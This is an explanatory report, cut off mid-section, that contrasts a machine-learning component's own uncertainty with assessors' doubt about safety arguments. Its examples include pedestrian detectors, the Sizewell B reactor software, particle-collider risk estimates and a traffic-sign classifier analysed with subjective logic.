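# Uncertainty in a machine-learning system versus uncertainty in the argument about it

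## What each kind of uncertainty is about

Engineers put machine-learning models into equipment whose mistakes can injure people, such as cars that brake for pedestrians or hospital software that flags patients who may be getting worse. Before such equipment goes into service, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, and that judgement involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is the model's uncertainty about a single output, such as whether a dark shape at the kerb is a person. The other is the uncertainty of the people who examine the model about whether their tests and reasoning support their conclusions about it. Because the two share a name and are both often given as percentages, it is easy to read one as information about the other.

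In this report, the component is the machine-learning model together with the processing immediately before and after it. The assessor is whoever judges a safety claim about the component, whether its developer, an outside reviewer, a regulator or a customer. Predictive uncertainty is the component's uncertainty about one output, given by a score, probability or interval that it produces. Assurance uncertainty is the assessor's doubt about whether the evidence and reasoning establish the claim.

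### A score, a failure rate and a belief

Suppose a pedestrian detector gives one camera image a score of 0.97. The score expresses the component's uncertainty about that image alone. A sharper picture or more training images of the same sort might bring it closer to certainty. A single mistake does not refute the score, because 0.97 leaves room for three errors in a hundred, but a long run of outputs can. If the detector is right about only 85% of the images it scores near 0.97, the scores are too high. Statisticians call the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that the probabilities a neural network produces need not match its actual chance of being right.

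The failure rate is how often the detector actually misses pedestrians on the roads where it operates. It is a fact about the detector and its surroundings together, not a belief that anyone holds, so it changes when engineers retrain the model or when the car moves to a snowier country. Learning more about the detector does not change the rate, but it can show that a statement about the rate was wrong.

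The assessor has a belief about the detector's failure rate, for example that it is very probably below 1 in 1,000. More tests, and checks that the tests resemble the roads, reduce the assessor's uncertainty. If the detector missed more often in operation than the belief allows, that would show the belief is wrong. Ten thousand extra tests can change the belief a lot without changing the detector. Retraining can lower the failure rate but leave the assessor less sure of it, because the old test results describe the previous model.

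### Where a safety argument can fail

Developers usually set out the grounds for such a belief in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians". Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on test reports and analyses. Confidence in a claim is the assessor's degree of belief that it is true. Engineers also call a detector's score its "confidence", which causes much of the confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty.

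A safety case can be complete and carefully checked but still wrong (Strigini, 2023). *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) identifies three kinds of assertion where an argument can go wrong. The first is about context, for example that the list of hazards is the right one for this system. The second is that the evidence is good enough, for example that a stress test shows a part can bear the expected forces. The third is about inference, for example that a system is safe if every listed hazard is under control. Any of these assertions can be false even if the others are true. For the detector, the context might be "motorways in daylight", the evidence 20,000 labelled images, and the inference that few misses on those images mean few missed people on the road.

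Evidence often fails for mundane reasons. Hawkins and colleagues mention test cases that do not capture the safety requirements, a faulty rule for deciding what counts as a pass, and testers who depart from the procedure or accidentally run the wrong version of the software. They also list poor test coverage, which for a machine-learning component means that the test data represent too little of what the component encounters in operation. None of these faults would change the scores the detector produces.

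An assurance deficit is an identified gap in knowledge that limits confidence in some part of the safety case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning might be wrong. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers claim that a program will always return a value, but they never ran the analysis that would find endless loops in its code. The missing analysis is the assurance deficit, and the possible endless loop is the defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which might be wrong because of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They warn that unaddressed defeaters lead to overconfidence in the system's safety.

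*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they attack: a rebutting defeater attacks a claim, an undermining defeater attacks evidence, and an undercutting defeater attacks an inference. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, asks developers to search systematically for defeaters and defeat each one, either by showing that it does not apply or by changing the system or the argument. A residual doubt is a defeater that nobody could remove and that the assessor has accepted, with a reason.

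### The assurance gap

Burton and Herd, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, put the relation between the assessor's estimate and the real failure rate into symbols. Let M be the component and i an input. A(i) holds when the input satisfies the assumptions about where and how the component operates. G(i, M(i)) holds when the output meets the safety requirement, for example that it locates a dangerous object to within 20 centimetres. Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A. Real models always leave some errors, so Burton and Herd ask for a probability instead:

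Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in operation, and AC is the acceptance criterion, say 0.999. The left side is one minus the failure rate. The weighting by P(i) matters because an error on a scene the car meets every hour does more harm than the same error on a scene it meets once in ten years.

Nobody knows P(i) exactly for a car in traffic. Testers have a finite set of inputs, and they count:

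λ = tested inputs where A holds and G fails ÷ tested inputs where A holds

Here every tested input has equal weight. Suppose a test set has 900 images in dry weather, with 9 failures, and 100 in rain, with 10 failures. Then λ is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3%. If rain makes up 40% of operation, the real failure rate is about 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, well outside the interval. The testers made no mistake, and more images in the same proportions would only bring the estimate closer to 1.9%.

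λ often involves a further substitution, because testers who cannot check G directly measure properties that they expect to go with it, such as robustness to sensor noise. Burton and Herd therefore treat the step from test result to real performance as an assumption, and call the possible difference between the two an "assurance gap". Assurance uncertainty, on their account, is ignorance of that difference. A gap of known size is harmless, because an assessor who knows that it rains 40% of the time can reweight the results and arrive at 4.6%.

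Statistics can close only part of the gap. Burton and Herd use a four-level scale, taken from Dow, that runs from randomness, through statistical confidence in an estimate and the completeness of the evidence, to knowledge of the structure that generates the events. A confidence interval belongs to the second level. The gap depends most on the upper two levels, where the assessor has to argue that the test images are the right ones and that the description of the road leaves out nothing important. Burton and Herd also find most of the problems at these two levels when they apply the scale to a pedestrian detector.

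Their definition of assurance uncertainty is wider than the two formulas because it includes doubt about whether the top claim is appropriate and whether the argument will stay valid over time. For example, if the requirement is detection at 50 metres but the car needs 70 metres to stop, the car would still hit people even if λ and the real failure rate were both zero.

### Chance and ignorance occur on both sides

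Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction. More data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, although *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. For example, a heat sensor might resolve an ambiguity in a dark camera image.

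A component's output can reflect either chance or ignorance, so the difference between the component's doubt and the assessor's is not simply the difference between chance and ignorance. Chance is the source of doubt when a pedestrian is half hidden behind a van in drizzle and the pixels may be compatible with both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Someone in a carnival costume may look like nothing in the training images, and the component's doubt then comes from ignorance. Engineers call the costume an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those on which they trained and tested the component.

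Developers often estimate the part of the uncertainty that comes from ignorance by training several models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. If every model puts the probability of a pedestrian at 50%, the usual formula attributes all the uncertainty to chance. If half the models say 0% and half say 100%, the average is still 50%, but the formula attributes all the uncertainty to ignorance. This second result is disputed. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that such a split counts as the greatest possible ignorance if one measures disagreement, but as almost none if one counts the candidate models not yet ruled out.

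The assessor's judgement also mixes chance with lack of knowledge. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance. The assessor does not know the probability of a miss, and 1,000 encounters leave a range of possible values, even for the sensor that never missed. Averaging over that range gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. If the team tested the three sensors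 only as a single unit, it would need roughly 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

The calculated failure rate depends heavily on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose that fog hides a pedestrian from the camera and the laser scanner together once in 10,000 encounters. That alone makes the failure rate about nine times the calculated figure, yet nine out of ten samples of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case. If the developers never thought of fog, the uncertainty is what Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call ontological, meaning that something relevant is missing from the developers' model of the world.

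So the choice between chance and ignorance does not settle whose uncertainty it is, and the component's estimate of its own ignorance cannot replace the assessor's. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticise earlier work for tying a model's uncertainty to its measured accuracy. A model's probabilities follow from its data and design and are not generally guaranteed to match reality, so checking them requires a reference from outside the model.

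### A confident detector that nobody tested at night

Suppose that a detector's scores average 97% on daytime tests and that it is right on 97% of them. Suppose too that the agreement holds at each level of score, so that the detector is calibrated by day. One fifth of its operation takes place at night, and the tests include no night images. Write a for its unknown accuracy at night. Its overall accuracy is then

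0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × a = 0.776 + 0.2a

which lies anywhere from 77.6%, if the detector is always wrong at night, to 97.6%, if it is always right. The scores it produces at night do not appear in the formula. It may well go on reporting 97%: Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, note that a system facing inputs unlike its training data can perform badly and at the same time have false confidence in its actions. If the safety case claims at least 95% overall, the claim is true exactly when a is 87% or more, and the daytime tests contain no night result from which to tell.

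An assessor would not expect a to be zero. The camera and the human shapes are the same at night as in daylight, and similar detectors have track records after dark. These are fair reasons for a narrower belief, but they are new evidence, and the developers have to state and defend them in the safety case. The developers could also restrict the claim to daylight, which moves the night out of A(i). The argument then depends on the context that the system operates only in daylight, which is false as long as one fifth of operation takes place at night.

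More daytime tests would help very little. Sampling error on the 97% is about one percentage point either way with 1,000 tests and about a third of a point with 10,000, both small compared with the 20-point range. If the detector got 90 out of 100 representative night images right, the estimate of its night accuracy, *a*, would be between roughly 83% and 94%, and the range due to night images would shrink to a little over two points.

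Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves an extreme version of this, in which all the training data come from one region and a hidden coin flip decides the labels in another. More data from the first region does not reduce the uncertainty about the second at all, while one observation from the second removes all of it. If a fraction η of the data comes from the second region, the uncertainty hardly falls until there are on the order of 1/η samples. Young also shows that the disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to nothing while the real uncertainty stays as large as before, so a detector's models could all make the same predictions about night scenes without having any information about them. Day and night on a real road share far more than Young's two regions do, and the assessor has to establish how much.

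### An unsure detector with thorough tests behind it

Suppose a detector is often uncertain, and its score falls below a threshold on 30% of inputs. A fallback then slows the car down and relies on a second sensor. Eilers and colleagues study a similar arrangement for software that chooses actions, where disagreement within an ensemble can trigger a switch to a cautious backup policy. They distinguish estimating uncertainty during operation, which addresses unpredictable behaviour in the component, from the safety argument, which must still show that the estimate catches the dangerous cases in time for the system to reach a safe state.

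Suppose the developers have done that work, testing the detector and its fallback together on 100,000 encounters, by day and night and in all weathers, in the proportions found in records of real traffic. The detector handled 70,000 encounters itself and missed 7 pedestrians. The fallback handled the other 30,000 and missed 6. That makes 13 misses in 100,000, and a cautious statistical estimate puts the rate below 3 in 10,000. If the claim is that the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the argument for it is strong, even though the detector was uncertain in 30% of encounters. That uncertainty slows the passengers' journey, but it is also part of the reason the system is safe.

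| | Strong argument | Weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Component mostly sure** | Rely on the component within the conditions that the argument covers. | The detector without night tests. The mistake is to take high scores as evidence for the claim. |
| **Component often unsure** | The detector with a tested fallback. The mistake is to take low scores as evidence against the claim. | The component needs improvement or a fallback, and the claim needs better evidence. |

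Taking high scores as evidence for the claim puts an untested system on the road. Taking low scores as evidence against it causes a less obvious problem. A manager who sees the car slow down for 30% of encounters may ask the engineers to lower the threshold until the figure is 5%. The detector then decides 25,000 more of every 100,000 encounters by itself, all of which it used to hand over because its scores were low, so the result of 13 misses in 100,000 no longer applies to the car.

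## Reactor software and a particle collider: when doubt about the argument outweighs the calculated risk

When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, the software that shuts down the reactor either starts the shutdown or fails to. It outputs no confidence score that could be confused with the assessor's own confidence, so it is a convenient case for working out how the assessor's doubt affects an estimate of risk.

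Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessment. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time exactly those circumstances recur, so in one sense its failures are not random. The uncertainty in the world comes from not knowing which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise. Engineers express it as a probability of failure on demand, the proportion of times the system fails to respond when the plant needs it. Uncertainty in the assessment, or assurance uncertainty, is doubt about a claim such as "the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001".

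### A tenfold weaker claim at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. A simpler secondary system, wired directly without computers, backed it up. In a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate without an acceptable safety case, and that the inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive tests.

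Many people doubted that this was possible. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that government advisers feared such a complex program would have undetected design faults and that the wired system did not cover every possible fault. Wilkie's *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (1993) described an open letter in which the British Computer Society called it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. Nuclear Electric, the company building the reactor, replied that its overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

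*Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the figures behind that reply. The two protection systems together were to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10 million. The original plan allowed the software 1 failure in 10,000 demands and the wired system 1 in 1,000, which multiply to the required figure if the systems fail independently. The evidence for the software came from the quality of its production, from tests and from static analysis, which examines code without running it. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that this evidence supported 1 in 10,000 with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000 could be made for the wired system, so the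 software needed only 1 in 1,000, and the regulators accepted this. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the tenfold reduction in the reliability claimed for the software to doubts about how it had been developed.

The evidence could support the weaker claim, though the software itself was no safer. After the reactor had its licence, engineers ran the software on a large sample of demands representative of real operation, and the results supported the figure of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. Littlewood adds that by 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation. This is much weaker evidence than the tests because real demands on a protection system are rare, and a system that failed once in 100 demands would still have about a three-in-four chance of handling 30 without a failure.

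Littlewood is bothered by the doubt that remained after the regulators accepted the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000. Nobody established how confident the regulators were in that figure, or how confident they needed to be. If they were 90% sure, what did they do about the other 10%? They seem to have reasoned informally that they had some confidence in 1 in 10,000, but not enough, so they would claim 1 in 1,000 and then treat that figure as if it were certain.

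### Turning doubt into a chance of failure

The same evidence can support different claims at different levels of confidence. Littlewood calculates that if software handles 4,602 representative test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that its probability of failure per demand is below 0.001. The assessor can also be 90% confident that it is below 0.0005, or 50% confident that it is below 0.00015. A failure probability is therefore of little use without a confidence level, and a safety case that includes only the probability is missing half of the assessor's judgement.

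Bloomfield and colleagues show how to put the two halves back together. Let p be the software's unknown probability of failure on demand. Suppose the assessor is willing to state only one belief about it, that p is below y, and holds that belief with doubt x, which means with confidence 1 − x. The assessor's probability that the next demand will end in failure is the average of p over all the values the assessor thinks possible. To find the largest average that fits the stated belief, move all the belief below y up to y itself, and all the belief above y up to 1, which stands for a system that fails every time. The average is then

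(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If y = 0.001 and x = 0.01, the assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011, which is eleven times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If engineers could support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with the same 99% confidence, the bound would fall only to 0.0101. Keeping the original claim but reducing the doubt to 0.001 would lower the bound to about 0.002.

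We can now check the regulators' reasoning at Sizewell. Suppose the plant needs a failure probability of 0.001, and the assessor hopes to justify it by being highly confident in 0.0001. If x is the assessor's doubt about this stronger claim, then x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x must not exceed 0.001. So x can be at most about 0.0009, and the assessor must be at least about 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Someone who believed the software was either perfect or useless would still need to be 99.9% sure it was perfect. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the confidence needed rises above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

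A bound of 0.011 is a degree of belief about one demand, not a failure rate over many, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using such a figure to predict a long run of demands. If each demand carried a separate 0.011 chance of failure, the software would survive 1,000 demands only about twice in 100,000 attempts. But in the worst case just described, there is a 99% chance that the failure probability is 0.001. Software of that quality survives 1,000 demands about 37% of the time, so the overall chance of survival is about 36%. The results differ because failures vary from one demand to the next, while an error in the assessor's judgment of the software would affect all 1,000 demands together.

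### What twelve experts believed

An assessor's beliefs are usually more graded than "0.001 or certain failure", so Bloomfield and colleagues also use a log-normal distribution, which has a single peak and a long tail towards high values. They apply it to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Level 2 covers failure probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and the less demanding level 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1.

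In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an assessor thinks a system's most likely failure probability is 0.003, well inside level 2. If the assessor is fairly sure of this, the mean is 0.004. If the assessor is only about 67% confident that the system is level 2 or better, the mean rises to 0.01, on the border with level 1, although the most likely value is still 0.003. About two-thirds of that mean comes from the one-third chance the assessor gives to values above 0.01. Extra uncertainty raises the mean because a failure probability cannot fall below zero but can easily be ten times higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a justification for safety assessors' habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2, which they often do.

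The researchers also ran a small study of how experts make such judgements. Twelve experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems, heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety-critical system and judged how likely one of its functions was to fail. Each expert could then ask for more information, which the researchers supplied individually, and judge again. The experts made a third judgement after everyone had seen all the information supplied to individuals, and a fourth after a group discussion. Three experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it belonged in level 2 or better, yet their mean estimate was 0.01, again on the border.

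Nobody knew the system's real failure rate, so we can't tell whether the doubters or the majority were closer to the truth. The panel was also very small, with twelve people, and Bloomfield and colleagues use the result mainly to show that a lopsided curve is plausible. Still, the 90% figure leaves out a quarter of the panel, so a regulator who heard only that figure would miss the study's best sign that the case was open to doubt.

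The study also suggests how severe the worst-case bound is. For 90% confidence in a failure probability below 0.01, the bound is 0.109, about eleven times the experts' own mean.

### The safety of a particle collider

Reactor software can at least go through thousands of test demands. Nobody can repeatedly try out whether a particle collider destroys the Earth, so the assurance has to come almost entirely from argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when physicists calculate the probability of such a catastrophe, the result holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The physicists supply P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but the public needs P(X):

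P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. A safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which brings the total to just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost none of that total comes from the physicists' calculation, so refining their figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change it.

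The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is the hardest quantity to estimate. Lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million reduces the total to about 2 in a billion, only twice the reported risk. Setting it to 1 gives the worst-case bound for the reactor software, where P(not A) is the doubt and P(X|A) is the claimed figure.

The one difference is that Bloomfield and colleagues' x is the probability that the claim is false, whereas P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and this seems to have happened with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars,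 and used this to put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

To gauge how often serious arguments contain serious flaws, Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may do better than medicine, but a retraction rate also excludes errors that nobody has found. The Brookhaven argument needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Mistakes can be in the arithmetic,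 the model of the particular case or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues then turn to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment, and a catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of catastrophe, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument for it. They do not show that the true figure is higher, and they call their numbers purely illustrative. They ask for further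 work on the two terms the physicists had left out.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the stakes would be just as high. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do it, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. This reply is less help with a collider, because physicists had proposed specific dangers and then argued against them. P(X|not A) measures how plausible those dangers remain if one of the arguments fails, and people who disagree about that number will still disagree after hearing the reply.

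Another objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the calculated risk was too high. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks. But when the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. For a risk of 10%, the same correction might only change the figure to 10.001%.

### How pessimistic the worst case is

Bishop and colleagues derive the same bound for software, and they concede that it is too conservative to be useful when the assessor has nothing except prior beliefs. Its harshest assumption is that software whose claim is false fails on every demand. One success is enough to refute that. After more successes, the worst case becomes software that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have survived so far, and the more demands it has survived, the less bad it can plausibly be. Bishop and colleagues calculated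 the bound for a claim of 0.0005:

| Demands survived without failure | Bound at 90% initial confidence | Bound at 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

A hundred demands handled without failure remove most of what doubt adds to the bound, provided that they represent real use and that somebody would have noticed a failure. No number of them can bring the bound below 0.0005, because the calculation assigns all the favourable belief to exactly that value. An assessor who gives some probability to the software having no faults can reach a lower bound. If 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence are belief that the software is faultless, 100 such demands reduce the bound to 0.00008. That belief may be reasonable for a small program that engineers have verified mathematically, but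 not for a pedestrian detector that has already missed people in its tests.

The worst case also has to be worked out separately for each claim and each body of evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the general point that a prior belief that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

A new system has no successes to count, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, weaken the assumption differently. They let the assessor replace certain failure with the highest failure probability he or she finds believable. If the claimed failure probability is 1 in a billion, the assessor is 99% confident in that claim, and the worst believable value is 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the claim. The worst believable value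 would have to be no higher than 1 in 10 million for the doubt to add no more than the claim itself.

With less extreme claims, the same change can almost remove the effect of doubt. In the earlier example of 99% confidence in 0.001, if the assessor is sure that the failure probability is at worst 0.01, the bound is 0.00109 instead of 0.011, only 9% above the claim. Whether doubt outweighs the calculated risk therefore depends on both how likely the claim is to be wrong and how wrong it could be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, so that assessors need not guess these numbers.

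Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes the argument with airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a new model would be accepting a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are also invented, and Strigini calls scheduled air travel remarkably safe. He suggests adding a backup claim. The manufacturer might argue from separate facts that even if the figure of 1 in 10 million is wrong, the risk is no worse than 1 in 10,000. If that claim were certain, the upper limit on the passenger's risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. The backup would add nothing if the main claim were certain, which may be why conventional safety cases make so little formal use of such material. Strigini says regulators are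 nevertheless glad to see it.

### A second line of argument

More evidence of the same kind cannot remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider software that has passed enough tests to give 99% confidence in a dependability claim, if the tests represent real operation. If there is a 1% chance that they do not, and the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false in that case, the total doubt is about 2%. Further tests of the same kind can reduce the doubt left by the test results, but not the doubt about whether the tests are representative. Similarly, more daytime images would not show how well a detector works at night.

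An argument that rests on different assumptions can reduce the part that tests leave behind. Bloomfield and Littlewood call each such argument a leg. In their example a leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, and its evidence leaves another 10% doubt even when the assumption is true. One leg alone gives 81% confidence in the claim. With two legs of this kind the result depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

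| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

A testing leg combined with a mathematical proof does better, reaching 98.1% if their assumptions fail independently. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the failures would be independent. If engineers discovered that their tests misrepresented real operation, they might reasonably wonder whether they had also misunderstood what the software was supposed to do. If they had, the proof would show that the software met the wrong requirements.

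Adding a second leg, or line of argument, can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety argument for software with one leg based on testing and another on proof. In one plausible example, the second leg cut the doubt to a third. With other starting beliefs, an entirely favourable second leg left the assessor less sure than before. Littlewood describes a similar effect within the testing leg alone, where more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. So many passes could mean either that the software was excellent or that the procedure for spotting failures did not work, and the assessor in this example had reason to take the second possibility seriously. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts ever hold beliefs that produce such results.

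The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider had several layers too. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's analysis of the fear that the machine might create a black hole. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes that matter could stop. If that were also wrong, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars would rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. Each layer covers some of the ways the previous one could fail, but all three rely on physicists' understanding of gravity.

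British nuclear regulation still uses two legs. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks for evidence of excellent production and for a separate examination by people independent of the supplier. The guide treats the legs as connected, because an examination that finds many faults also casts doubt on the production. It gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and expects 95% to 99% confidence in conservative figures of this kind. Even at 99% confidence, the chance of failure could be about 1 in 100 if a system whose claim proved false failed every time, but inspectors evidently do not assume this. However, where the most important safety functions need more than one system and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work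 without a computer, as the wired system did at Sizewell.

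## A traffic-sign classifier: how far a measured 98% can be trusted

Unlike the reactor software, a neural network that reads traffic signs gives a score with each answer. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) uses such scores, along with the size and coverage of the test data, to work out how far an assessor should trust a measured success rate of 98%. It combines the component's uncertainty and the assessor's in a single interval.

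### 470 signs found, 10 missed

The network is part of an imagined highway pilot, which drives the car on motorways and must return control to the driver at roadworks, so the dangerous error is missing a construction sign. Herd and Burton trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Of the 12,629 test images, 480 show construction signs. The network recognised 470 of these and missed 10, so its recall, the share of construction signs that it finds, is 97.9%. Herd and Burton say this is not good enough for safety, but they ask how far the figure itself can be trusted.

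Herd and Burton give the size of the training set as 51,840 images. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, give that figure in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) as the size of the whole collection, including the test images. If the network had trained on the test images, the 98% would be worthless. The figure is probably a slip, because Herd and Burton's counts of construction signs, 1,500 for training and 480 for testing, fit the benchmark's three-to-one split. But no calculation from the 470 correct and 10 incorrect classifications could reveal this kind of doubt.

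### From counts to an opinion

Herd and Burton use subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that rest on limited evidence. Its basic unit is an opinion, which splits one unit of belief about a statement into belief b, disbelief d and uncommitted uncertainty u. If r observations support the statement and s contradict it, then

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

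The uncertainty u is 1 with no observations, 0.5 after two, and about 0.004 after 480. The 2 is a convention, equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For the construction signs, the opinion is b = 0.975, d = 0.021 and u = 0.004.

Every opinion of this kind corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the true recall is. Its height at recall x is proportional to xʳ(1 − x)ˢ, the chance of getting these hits and misses if the true recall were x. For 470 hits and 10 misses, the curve is narrow and peaks at 97.9%. Herd and Burton give its 95% interval as 95.6% to 99.1%, and suggest that a cautious assessor might assume the lower end.

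The 0.975 refers to the statement that the network will recognise a construction sign, and is not confidence in a safety claim. For that statement, b and d mostly repeat the measured rates of success and failure, and only u reflects how much evidence there is. Confidence in a safety claim such as "recall is above 95%" is the area under the curve to the right of 0.95, which here is 99.9%.

### Two discounts

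Subjective logic has a rule called trust discounting for second-hand information. If Bob tells Alice his opinion of a shop and Alice does not fully trust Bob, she keeps part of his belief and disbelief and moves the rest into uncertainty. With t for her belief that Bob is reliable, her own opinion becomes

b′ = t × b

d′ = t × d

u′ = 1 − t × (b + d)

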